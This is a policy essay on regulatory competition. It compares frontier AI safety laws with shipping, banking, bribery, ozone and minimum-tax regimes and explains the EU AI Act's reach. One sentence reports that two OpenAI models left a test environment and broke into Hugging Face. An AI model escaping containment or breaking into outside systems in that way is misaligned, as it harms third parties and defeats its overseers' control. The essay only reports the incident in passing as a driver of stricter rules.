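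Corporate tax revenue held up as rates fell. It averaged 3.5 per cent of GDP in 2023, more than before the pandemic. In poor countries it had risen from 0.8 per cent in 2000 to 3.1 per cent. The Tax Foundation explains that governments generally made up for lower rates by removing tax reliefs. Looking only at headline rates would therefore exaggerate how much companies gained, just as reading only labour laws would miss weak enforcement.

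### When undercutting appears

Mobility explains much of the difference between these fields. A company can often move its taxable profit to another country through its accounts without moving its factories or staff, but to escape a pollution rule it has to build a new plant elsewhere. Devereux and colleagues provide the best evidence that mobility matters, because they could compare countries that let money leave with countries that did not.

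The cost of the rule also matters. A tax takes a share of all profit, whereas most environmental rules add little to a firm's costs. The measurable losses are in the industries where these rules add the most.

In theory, governments should also be more tempted to undercut each other when the harm falls on other countries, because they keep the business while others bear part of the damage. But undercutting can happen even when the harm is mostly domestic. The 2013 study found signs of a race to weaken trade union protections, which mainly harms a country's own workers. Governments may undercut each other wherever the people harmed have less influence than the businesses that gain.

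### How far frontier AI meets these conditions

A training run is the easiest part of an AI business to move, since engineers can rent chips in another country and use them remotely. Chinese companies already do this to get round export controls.

Data centres are much harder to move. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, cites an OpenAI estimate that a five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. An owner is unlikely to abandon one over a duty to report accidents. But the owner can choose a country before construction starts, so governments may still compete hard for new data centres.

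The need for advanced chips further limits where a developer can move, because a country with no safety law is of little use if the United States won't allow the chips to be exported there. Researchers do move between countries and often change employers, but a developer leaving California would have to persuade hundreds of them to move together.

The cost of safety rules varies widely. California mostly requires large developers to write and publish documents and submit reports, which is cheap for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Delay costs much more. Abiri reports that the Chinese company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months in 2023 until regulators finished a security assessment. A developer whose model may be out of date within a year would have a strong incentive to avoid such a delay.

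Regulators can shorten the delay that safety reviews cause. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after a 1992 law made drug companies pay fees towards the cost of reviews. If a safety test took three weeks instead of six months, a rival country would gain much less by not requiring it.

Frontier AI clearly meets the third condition, because the damage can cross borders. But a country that fails to regulate could also suffer, which gives it some reason for caution.

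Competition is therefore likely to be strongest over rules that slow down a release or depend on where the work is done, such as security standards for data centres. It is likely to be weakest over reports that cost little to prepare and tests that a developer must pass to reach a valuable market, because the developer can't escape those duties by moving its engineers or computers.

Companies' threats are poor evidence of what they will do. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in May 2023 that the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. By August 2026 OpenAI was among more than 180 organisations that had signed a European code on labelling AI-made content. Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that developers might have to move overseas, but the company was concerned about electricity supply. The United Nations University article warns of developers fleeing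 safety audits but gives no example of one that has.

### Delays and retreats

The European Union has postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, also postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. These dates are from 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (roughly, "EU AI regulation enters the stage of real enforcement").

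Competition may explain part of the delay. In April 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to make Europe a global leader in AI and asked companies how to lighten the burden of the act. But the EU was also not ready to enforce the act, which was a reason to delay whatever its rivals did. By March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement, although the deadline was August 2025.

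More importantly, the delay did not cover frontier models. On 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Office gained the power to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, examine the models, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market. If the EU had delayed the other rules because it feared losing AI developers, it would have had more reason to delay these powers, which directly affect the leading companies.

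EU member states might also undercut one another through the sandboxes they are setting up, in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will shop around for the most convenient sandbox. This prediction fits the American and labour studies, in which governments competed through how they applied the law.

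In the United States, supporters of looser AI rules explicitly cite rivalry with China. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, calling its requirements a threat to American leadership. In May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and supporters warned that state laws would make the country lose the race to China, but Congress did not enact the ban. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. States have continued to legislate, and Illinois adopted its audit requirement seven months after the order.

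Commercial interests could also explain these moves. OpenAI and Google had both asked for relief from state laws, and a company that sells in fifty states would prefer one set of rules even if China had no AI industry. A company that dislikes a rule for commercial reasons also has an incentive to mention China, so we can't determine from public statements by officials and companies how much each motive mattered.

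Britain is a better example of chill. It postponed a comprehensive AI bill, which Abiri attributes to fears that prescriptive rules would scare off investors. But the headline of the newspaper report Abiri cites mentions plans for a more "comprehensive" bill, which is a different reason. The government has since chosen to seek an international agreement through the G20 before passing a law at home. A country in the two-country game would do the same if it wanted strict rules but feared being the only one to have them.

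China softened its rules without abandoning them. A 2023 draft regulation on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering any service and to guarantee that the service's output was accurate. The final version dropped the general licence and eased the accuracy rule, but kept security assessments and strict control of political content. By March 2025, 346 services had registered. Abiri concludes that China's popular image as a "wild west" of AI is largely a myth.

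### New laws despite the rivalry

California is the hardest case to explain if governments compete by weakening their rules. Several leading developers are based there, and it has more to lose than almost anywhere if they leave, yet it passed an AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois followed. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, although the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

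Competition among the American states looks more like a race to the top than a race to the bottom. Illinois added a yearly audit that California does not require, and Massachusetts is considering independent tests of the models themselves. New York weakened its rules on one point. The bill its legislature first passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act replaced that ban with duties close to California's. Competition may have been one reason for the change, and the convenience of having one set of duties for both states may have been another.

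These laws are weak evidence against the theory because they create few of the conditions that would lead governments to compete by weakening their rules. The duties cost little to meet, and a company that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to follow California's law. A law that delayed every release by three months would be a better test, but no American state has passed one.

Accidents can also push governments towards stricter rules. A politician who expects voters to blame the government for the next accident has a reason to be strict whatever other countries do. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the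 AI Office to use its powers more actively.

### Whether deregulation pays

Abiri argues that governments have persuaded themselves to pursue "mutually assured deregulation", in which each country removes safeguards to get ahead and all become less safe. The strategy makes sense only under three assumptions, all of which Abiri rejects: that a lead in AI lasts, that safety rules slow developers down significantly, and that reaching the frontier first makes a country safer on balance.

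The evidence against a lasting lead is fairly strong. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity. Still, a lead of a few months could matter if the leader used its models to speed up the next round of research, and Abiri accepts that the value of a lead depends on what a country can do with it.

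The evidence that regulation helps innovation is weaker. Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial start-ups test products under supervision. Those that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but regulators chose the participants, so many might have done better anyway. Abiri also cites Dechezleprêtre and Sato's 2017 review to show that environmental rules encourage innovation. Such rules do encourage it, but the review found that the benefits did not appear large enough to cover the regulated firms' costs. It is safer to conclude that moderate rules cost little, which is enough to refute the claim that any safety law would be ruinous.

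If Abiri is right that strict safety rules drive away almost no business, the two-country game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Strictness becomes the better choice whatever the neighbour does, as it did when extraterritorial rules kept developers from leaving. Governments that don't regulate are then making a mistake, and better evidence might change their minds without a treaty. A treaty is more useful if Abiri is partly wrong and strict countries lose something they value, whether business or a lead over a rival.

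### Between one global rule and one powerful regulator

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold also describe AI regulation as a game, but with companies as players. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies comply or evade. The government then pursues the evaders or tolerates them, and the companies may leave. Between countries, this can lead to four outcomes: different national rules that coexist without conflict, agreed common rules, one powerful regulator whose rules spread everywhere, or separate markets with separate products.

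They expect something close to the last, which they call strategic fragmentation. Governments will insist on their own rules where they see power at stake, as with computing infrastructure and training data, and cooperate where it benefits them. The full article, *AI regulation* (2025), describes a trade-off behind this. If countries' rules differ and foreign companies can still sell freely, companies will exploit the gaps. If each country closes the gaps on its own, companies lose the savings of selling one product worldwide. Groups of like-minded countries might avoid both problems by agreeing on common rules, but their interests differ and the stakes are high.

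The paper's prediction about computing power has held up well, as the American restrictions on chips and rented computing show. Its claim that companies will probably have to build a separate model for each jurisdiction is less convincing, because a frontier model costs so much to train. The paper was also written while the ten-year ban on state laws was before Congress, and it cites the proposal as a sign that the United States was moving towards the industry's preferences. Congress rejected the ban, and several states passed laws that the industry had not wanted.

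The scheme is also so broad that few events could prove it wrong, since it allows for different rules, shared rules and a mixture of the two. Even so, it does not obviously account for what has happened with frontier models so far. California, New York and the EU now require similar safety plans and accident reports, although there was no treaty and none of them forced the others. Legislators copied what they liked, and they have most readily copied the duties that cost developers least.

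## What curbed undercutting in shipping, banking, bribery, ozone and tax

AI safety laws are too new to offer much evidence about what stops governments from undercutting one another, but five older areas of regulation offer more. In each, governments feared that lax countries would take business from strict ones, and many agreed on rules to prevent it.

### Ships and the ports they need

A shipowner can choose which country regulates a ship. If a Greek company registers its tanker in Liberia, Liberia has the main responsibility for the ship's safety and the crew's working conditions, even when the tanker is carrying Saudi oil to Rotterdam. Sailors' unions call this kind of registration a flag of convenience. Panama and Liberia attracted owners in the twentieth century with low taxes and light supervision. Together with the Marshall Islands, they now register more than 40% of the world's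 merchant tonnage.

In March 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a supertanker under the Liberian flag, ran aground off Brittany and caused a huge oil spill. Several European countries were about to start an agreement on crews' living and working conditions. The public outcry pushed them towards a broader one that also covered safety and pollution, according to *Paris Memorandum of Understanding*, a history from the international ports association IAPH. Fourteen countries signed the broader agreement in Paris in January 1982, and 27 maritime authorities now belong.

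Members of the *1982 Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control* promised to inspect foreign ships in their ports and hold them to existing treaties on matters such as fire protection, oil pollution and crew training. The memorandum's current wording requires them to do this "without discrimination as to flag". It set no new safety standards, and each member enforces only the treaties it has joined.

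If inspectors in Rotterdam find that a ship's fire doors don't close, they can detain it until the owner repairs them. The owner must also pay for the inspection before the ship leaves, and an appeal doesn't suspend the detention. The members also publish white, grey and black lists of flags, based on how often each flag's ships were detained over three years. They should refuse entry to a ship under a grey flag after its third detention in two years, and to one under a black flag after its third in three years. A ship's first ban lasts at least three months, and its second at least a year.

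Under the no-more-favourable-treatment clause, members of a shipping treaty must hold visiting ships from non-member countries to the treaty's standard, so a flag country cannot shield its ships by staying out. Ship Inspection's *What is the “no more favourable treatment” rule?* gives the example of a treaty annex on air pollution from ships. Many countries have not joined it, but their ships must still meet it to pass inspection in a port that applies it. Even a country that earns money from foreign shipowners can want such a clause once it has accepted the treaty. Lo Piccolo (2022), writing on behalf of the Bahamas ship registry in *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, explains that the clause protects ships of ratifying countries from a competitive disadvantage.

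In the two-country game, the clause takes away much of the reward for staying outside. An owner can still register a ship in a lax country but can't save money on fire doors if the ship trades with Europe.

Inspectors detained ships after nearly 10 per cent of inspections in 2000 and about 3 per cent in 2019. The Paris MoU (2026) reports that the rate had risen to 4.18 per cent by 2025, when its members also banned 19 ships. These figures are hard to interpret because a low rate can mean good ships or lenient inspectors, and a rise can mean that inspectors have become better at choosing which ships to board.

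The Tokyo MoU, a similar arrangement in Asia and the Pacific, carried out 35,546 inspections in 2025. WorldPorts' *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025* quotes the MoU's claim that the fall in accidents, which tracked the fall in detentions, proves that inspections work. But satellite navigation and newer ships could have reduced both, and there is no comparable group of ports without inspections. The case that port inspections made a lax flag less useful is stronger than the case that they caused most of the improvement in safety.

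Port bans also have no effect on ships that stay away. Crew Mirror's *Paris MoU Targets Fraudulent Certificates in Maritime Sector* reports that the Paris MoU's governing committee acknowledged this limit in May 2026, at a meeting where it also discussed the growing number of ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates. A tanker that carries Russian oil to Asia under a false flag may never enter a port where the ban would apply.

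### Banks and the eight per cent rule

A bank's capital is its shareholders' money, which is lost first if its loans go bad. Capital generally costs banks more than deposits do, so a bank allowed to hold less of it can charge less for loans. After Latin American governments struggled to repay their debts in 1982, the US Congress told regulators to strengthen banks' capital. American bankers objected that Japanese banks, which held much less capital, would take their customers. By the late 1980s most of the world's ten largest banks were Japanese.

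The United States and Britain agreed on a common capital standard in January 1987. Large international banks could hardly do without offices in New York and London, and other governments expected the two countries to apply their standard to foreign banks there. Japan reached an agreement with them within months. In July 1988 bank supervisors from twelve countries, meeting in Basel, set a minimum capital ratio of 8 per cent, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. Japan won a concession that let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital.

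The 8 per cent applied to a bank's loans after an adjustment for risk. A bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company, $4 for a $100 mortgage, and none for a $100 bond from the government of a rich country. The Basel accord was not a treaty, so countries adopted it through their own laws, and more than 100 eventually did. Since 1991, American law has also required the Federal Reserve to examine how a foreign bank's home country supervises it before the bank may open an American branch.

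The average capital ratio of large banks in the main member countries rose from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Investors and a recession were also pushing banks to hold more capital in those years, so the accord can't explain the whole increase.

A higher ratio also did not necessarily mean a safer bank. Banks had to hold the same $8 of capital against a loan to Toyota as against a loan to a failing restaurant chain, although the Toyota loan was much less likely to go bad. They therefore had a reason to sell their safest loans to investors and keep the risky ones, which paid more interest. They needed no capital for a promise to lend that lasted a year or less, and they began to offer 364-day credit lines. A later version of the rules let large banks use their own estimates of risk. In July 2007 the British bank Northern Rock announced a bigger dividend because the new rules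 would let it hold less capital, and that September its depositors queued to withdraw their money.

Access to New York and London solved the problem of foreign competitors but did not stop this kind of avoidance, which happened inside the member countries. An AI developer could similarly avoid a computation threshold by training a model just below it.

The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argued in 1998 that the Basel accord mainly served American politicians, who could satisfy voters by regulating banks and satisfy bankers by imposing costs on Japanese rivals. If they are right, the shared minimum standard resulted less from a common wish for safety than from the power of the American and British governments. But it still removed the bankers' main argument against a stricter American rule.

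### Bribes paid abroad

In 1977 the United States became the first country to make it a crime for its companies to bribe foreign officials. Scandals had embarrassed several large corporations, and the chairman of one of them, Gulf Oil, endorsed the bill. Sunlight Foundation's *Influence Abroad* (2016) reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers opposed it as unnecessary and unenforceable. After it passed, American companies complained that European and Japanese competitors could still bribe officials to win contracts. Some European countries let firms deduct the bribes from their taxable income.

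Other countries did not follow the American example for twenty years. In 1988 Congress required the president to negotiate with the other members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and the members signed a convention in 1997. Each must punish its own companies and citizens for bribing officials abroad, so extraterritorial reach is part of the minimum standard they share.

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention has no court and no trade penalties. Members review one another and publish the results, and the country under review can't block its own report. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky, 2017) quotes a review that criticised Australia because only one of 28 referrals to its federal police had led to prosecutions. The first two rounds of reviews focused on whether members had passed suitable laws, and the third, which began in 2010, focused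 on whether they punished anyone for breaking them.

American prosecutors did most of the enforcement. Their law covers many foreign companies, including those that sell shares in the United States. Brewster (2020) argues that the convention allowed them to use this power widely, because they could now pursue American companies and their foreign rivals under a principle that other governments had accepted. At that time, foreign corporations had received seven of the ten largest penalties under the American law.

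These cases seem to have changed what other governments did. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, compared American action abroad with other countries' enforcement of their own foreign-bribery laws. A country in which American prosecutors had intervened was twenty times more likely to enforce its law. A government may prefer prosecuting its own companies to having a foreign court do it. But American prosecutors did not pick countries at random. They may have intervened where bribery was easiest to prove, which would have made local prosecutions easier too. The finding is therefore strong evidence of a link, but weaker evidence that American pressure caused all of the difference in enforcement.

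Few managers admit to a crime, so it is harder to establish whether companies bribed less. When a survey in Vietnam asked foreign investors directly about bribery, a third refused to answer. Jensen and Malesky used a method that estimates the share of firms that paid without revealing which ones. They gave half the managers a list of harmless steps in registering a business and asked only how many they had taken. The other half got the same list plus an informal payment to speed things up. If the first group averaged 2 steps and the second 2.25, about 25 per cent of the firms had paid.

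Before the third round of reviews, 30 per cent of firms from convention countries had paid bribes when they registered, against 23 per cent of firms from other countries. Afterwards the share fell by 8 percentage points among firms from convention countries and rose to nearly 27 per cent among the others, according to Jensen and Malesky's summary for Good Authority, a political science website. Their academic article gives a fall of nearly 20 points. The decline came from firms whose home countries actively prosecuted bribery. Among firms from convention countries with weak enforcement, bribery stayed about the same. The survey also asked about kickbacks on government contracts, but those answers were inconclusive.

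The increase among outsiders surprised Jensen and Malesky, who thought bribery might simply have been growing in Vietnam. Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) proposed another explanation, which they called regulatory leakage. When a Japanese company stops paying bribes, a bribe is more likely to win the contract for a competitor from a country outside the convention, so that competitor has more reason to pay one.

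Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and “Leakages” in International Regimes*, tested this idea using data on 195 countries from 2000 to 2019. They counted a bribery case only if authorities outside the company's home country had acted on it first, because a government that prosecuted its own companies vigorously would otherwise have made them look unusually corrupt. They compared companies from countries that had entered the third round of reviews with those from countries that hadn't, and separated markets by how much the two groups competed in them.

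Where companies from reviewed countries competed little with outsiders, their bribery fell by about 7 cases per 10,000 pairs of countries a year, a drop as large as the average for countries not yet under review. Where the two groups competed most, the gap between them grew by about 20 cases. If companies from reviewed countries also cut back by 7 there, bribery by outsiders must have risen by about 13, nearly twice the reduction. The data can't confirm that the reviewed companies cut back equally in both settings. A similar test of the second round of reviews, which mostly checked legal texts, found no discernible effect.

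The convention's dependence on American prosecutors became a problem in 2025. In February President Trump suspended most new foreign-bribery investigations for 180 days. The White House's *Executive Order 14209* (2025) argues that excessive enforcement "actively harms American economic competitiveness", much as companies had argued in the 1980s. New guidelines ended the pause in June but aimed to reduce the burden on American companies, according to *DOJ Announces New Foreign Corrupt Practices Act Enforcement Guidelines* (Anders, Savarese and Flodr, 2025). Mondaq's *FCPA Year in Review* describes almost no American enforcement in the first three quarters of 2025. Enforcement has not stopped entirely, as Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports a guilty plea by a former aircraft-maintenance salesman, although his employer had settled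 its part of the case in 2012.

French politicians had complained of the opposite bias. *FCPA Enforcement* (Stobwasser, Bleazard and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 report for the French government that accused the United States of using its bribery law as a weapon, mainly against European companies. When one country does most of the enforcing, foreigners may see the law as economic warfare, while that country's own companies may see it as a handicap.

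Other members may not fill the gap. By the end of 2024, governments had punished at least 752 people and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026), but 16 of the 46 parties had never reported any conviction or penalty. New criminal penalties against individuals had slowed from about 30 a year to about 22 before the American pause. Kozlov (2026), in *Obstacles to Europe’s Emerging Role in Global Anti-Corruption Enforcement*, sees signs that European governments will uphold the rules without the United States. That would test whether a minimum standard can last without its strongest enforcer.

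### Gases that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were cheap gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet light. If other countries stopped making CFCs, a country that continued could still benefit from the ozone they protected and might also take their customers.

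In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended production almost completely, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. Article 4 required members to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later to stop selling CFCs to them and buying products from them that contained the gases, such as refrigerators. A non-member could avoid these bans by showing that it met the limits anyway.

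A ban like this becomes stronger as more countries join. A country might earn a profit of 10 from selling refrigerators abroad and have to spend 3 to replace CFCs. If members buy a fifth of its exports, the ban costs it 2 and it is better off staying out. If they buy half, the ban costs it 5 and it is better off joining. Its own market then closes to the remaining outsiders, who lose more by holding out. The protocol could not take effect until at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the ban threatened a large loss from the start.

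In the two-country game, lax neighbours could stay lax because neither had a reason to punish the other. The ratification threshold offered a way out because no government had to act until enough others had joined, and after that each had less to gain by waiting.

Money also mattered. In 1990 rich members created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country has since ratified it, and they have phased out about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

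The ozone treaty had the best result of the five, but it is hard to say how much its trade ban contributed. Members never had to use the ban against a major producer, and if the threat alone was enough, it would have left little evidence. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found in 1997 that many countries had already cut their emissions before the treaty's limits applied, and that richer ones had generally cut more. Manufacturers such as DuPont were developing substitutes that they could sell at a higher price. For the United States, the expected reduction in skin cancer alone was worth more than the cost of the controls, while few governments see an AI safety law as so clearly in their own interest.

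Members also caught a serious violation. In 2018, scientists measuring the air in remote places reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal factories, and emissions fell. The treaty relied on governments to report their own production, but scientists could measure the gas from far away.

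### A minimum tax on large companies

After decades of falling corporate tax rates, more than 130 governments agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with annual revenue of €750 million or more should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country.

Suppose a German drug company makes a profit of €100 million in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. The company pays €5 million there and owes a top-up of €10 million. The low-tax country can collect the top-up itself. If it doesn't, Germany can, because the company has its headquarters there. If Germany had not adopted the rules, other countries where the group has staff and property could divide the €10 million among themselves under the undertaxed profits rule.

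The company pays €15 million in every case, so the low-tax country attracts little business by charging less. If it doesn't collect the €10 million, another country will. This removes the reward for undercutting, even if the low-tax country doesn't agree to the rules. A partial exemption based on payroll and buildings still leaves governments some room to compete for real factories and offices.

Low-tax countries responded quickly. Ireland, whose 12.5 per cent rate had attracted many American technology and drug companies, has charged large groups 15 per cent since 2024. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one at 15 per cent for large groups in 2025. The timing and the rate suggest that the agreement caused these changes. It is too early to measure how much profit companies have moved back, and governments can return some of the tax to companies through subsidies and tax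 credits.

The United States did not adopt the rules and objected when others applied them to its companies. In 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that used the undertaxed profits rule, but dropped it after the G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups. The wider membership accepted a detailed arrangement in January 2026. Under that arrangement, foreign governments no longer collect top-ups from American-based groups on profits made in third countries, but a low-tax country may still collect its own top-up on profits made there.

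American groups remain subject to a separate American minimum tax on foreign profits, but they can average their taxes across high-tax and low-tax countries when calculating it. A country that collects no top-up may therefore be more attractive to an American group than to a German one. For companies from the country with the most power to resist the agreement, the arrangement restores some of the competition that the agreement was supposed to end.

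### Comparing the five

| | Floor | Equal treatment | Reach over outsiders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shipping** | Treaties on safety, pollution and crews | Strong: same standard for every flag | Strong in members' ports, none elsewhere | Good: far fewer detentions than in 2000, despite a recent rise |
| **Banking** | Capital of 8 per cent | Fairly strong, with a concession to Japan | Strong over banks that needed New York or London | Mixed: higher ratios, much avoidance |
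| **Bribery** | Duty to punish bribery abroad | Strong in principle, uneven in practice | Weak over firms with no link to a country that prosecutes | Mixed: less bribery by members' firms, more by some rivals |
| **Ozone** | Production limits, then a phase-out | Strong, with more time for developing countries | Strong: a trade ban, lifted for outsiders that complied | Very good: almost complete phase-out |
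| **Tax** | 15 per cent for large groups | Weaker since the American exemption | Strong, except over American groups | Promising: low-tax countries raised rates for large groups |

Every field had a common minimum standard, but the standard alone did not deter outsiders from undercutting it. Liberia could have ignored the shipping treaties if its ships had not needed European ports. National treatment alone would have been even weaker, because Liberia could have kept its own lax rules.

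Extraterritorial reach was also weak without a shared minimum standard, at least in bribery. The United States had its law for twenty years before the convention, and its companies complained while other governments did nothing. Prosecutions of foreign companies became common only after those governments had accepted the same principle. Brewster's account and Kaczmarek and Newman's results together indicate that the shared standard made the American cases legitimate, and that these cases led other members to take it seriously.

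The best results came where countries agreed on a minimum standard and made access to something valuable depend on meeting it. Shipping and ozone come closest to this pattern. Equal treatment helped make the conditions acceptable. A port that checks the fire doors of every foreign ship can defend a detention with evidence, while a ban on Liberian ships alone would have looked protectionist. The ozone rules similarly made an allowance for countries outside the agreement that met its limits.

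Countries in the bribery convention could punish their own companies for paying bribes, but they set no access condition that required foreign competitors to prove they paid none. Some business went to companies that still paid bribes. An AI agreement that restrained members' developers but left their markets open to everyone else would risk the same problem.

These cases probably make international rules look more successful than they are, because people who write about international agreements return to the Montreal Protocol for its success. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but, unlike Montreal, had no trade ban. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011. Kyoto also required much more expensive changes than Montreal, so the missing trade ban is only part of the explanation.

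Undercutting persists in shipping when ships are scrapped. European Union rules require owners to scrap European-flagged ships at approved yards. Many owners avoid this by changing the flag shortly before the last voyage and then selling the ship to a beach yard in South Asia. Ports can't deter them by threatening to refuse the ship entry, because it will never come back.

Bribery is the only one of the five fields where researchers compared members' companies with outsiders in detail, and they found that outsiders had got worse. Similar studies of shipping or banking might have found leakage there too. Port inspections, for example, would have achieved less than they appear to have if many dangerous ships had moved to other routes.

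Most of what these regimes regulated was also fairly easy to observe. An inspector can test a ship's fire door, an auditor can examine a bank's accounts, and a monitoring station can detect a banned gas thousands of kilometres from the factory. Bribery is the exception, and researchers needed a special survey to measure it. An AI model on sale is about as easy to inspect as a ship in port, but a developer's security and in-house use of its models are harder to inspect.

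## What the EU AI Act has changed outside Europe

The EU AI Act, like the GDPR, reaches companies outside the EU. A frontier model developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou that wants customers in the EU has the same duties as one in Paris. The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the power to enforce them began a year later.

### How the Act reaches foreign developers

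The EU AI Act's *Article 2* covers every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider has its offices. Placing a model on the market means making it available there for the first time. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer can do this by offering the model for download, selling access through the cloud or building the model into an app. The rule applies even if the model is free, as the law firm Freshfields points out. Internal use can also count if the company needs the model to provide a service to others or if the use affects the rights of people in the EU.

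Suppose a Canadian developer licenses its model to a company in Berlin, which builds it into a chatbot for German customers. The developer has to meet the Act's duties for the model, although it never deals with the German public. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the developer can avoid these duties by explicitly excluding the EU market. If the Berlin company used the model anyway, it would have to meet the duties itself.

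The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. It therefore largely does not apply to a model that a developer trains in Texas and never offers in Europe.

A provider's duties depend mainly on how much computation went into training. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, images or video. Above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model is less capable than expected from the computation used, but the heavier duties apply unless the Commission agrees.

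The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider to keep technical documentation for regulators, explain its model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements unless the model poses a systemic risk.

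*Article 55* of the EU AI Act adds duties on testing, risk, incidents and security for providers of models with systemic risk. The testing must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", so the article doesn't clearly require providers to look for a danger that would arise only in Brazil.

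Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU before it puts a model on the market there. The representative has many more duties than one under the GDPR, who mainly receives letters from regulators and customers. It must check that the provider has met its obligations, keep the technical documentation for ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the article doesn't require a deposit against fines, so a company with no money in Europe could still leave a fine unpaid, as Clearview appears to have done.

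### Copyright and training abroad

The Act's copyright rule is meant to stop developers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by training models in countries with looser copyright law. Suppose a French newspaper opts out of AI training, as European law allows, and a developer copies its articles in Osaka to train a model, as Japanese law generally permits. If the developer then sells the model in Lyon, under Recital 106 of the Act it should have a policy of respecting the opt-out, even though the copying took place in Japan. A developer that sells the model only in Japan can ignore the opt-out.

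In the two-country game, this removes the part of the reward for lax rules that comes from European customers. Japan keeps its own rule, but a developer that does a lot of business in Europe gains little by training models under it.

The legal basis is weaker than the recital's wording suggests. A recital helps judges interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. Article 53 requires a policy on complying with EU copyright law, which doesn't normally govern copying in another country. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) treats the recital as central to this dispute. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* argues that the recital extends only the duty to have a policy, especially on opt-outs, beyond the EU. A court might therefore decide that the newspaper has no claim for the copying in Osaka, but the AI Office could still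 fine the developer for lacking a proper policy.

It is also hard to check whether a developer followed its policy. It may not be possible to tell from a finished model which articles it was trained on, so the AI Office would have to rely heavily on the developer's own records. This is the same problem as in Swire's car factory example, where the EU can control the sale of the product but cannot easily see how the company made it.

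### Powers to inspect, restrict and fine

Under the procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission can demand the weights and source code of a model it wants to test, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the examiners do. If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months.

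In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. The Act does not generally require developers to wait for the Commission's approval before releasing a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* therefore overstates the European rule when it describes American developers as facing "pre-release review" on both sides of the Atlantic.

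*Article 93* also sets a condition on milder measures, allowing the European Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has already raised serious and substantiated concern about it. The AI Office therefore needs people who can carry out such evaluations or supervise them.

A shortage of staff may be the AI Office's main weakness. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reports that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

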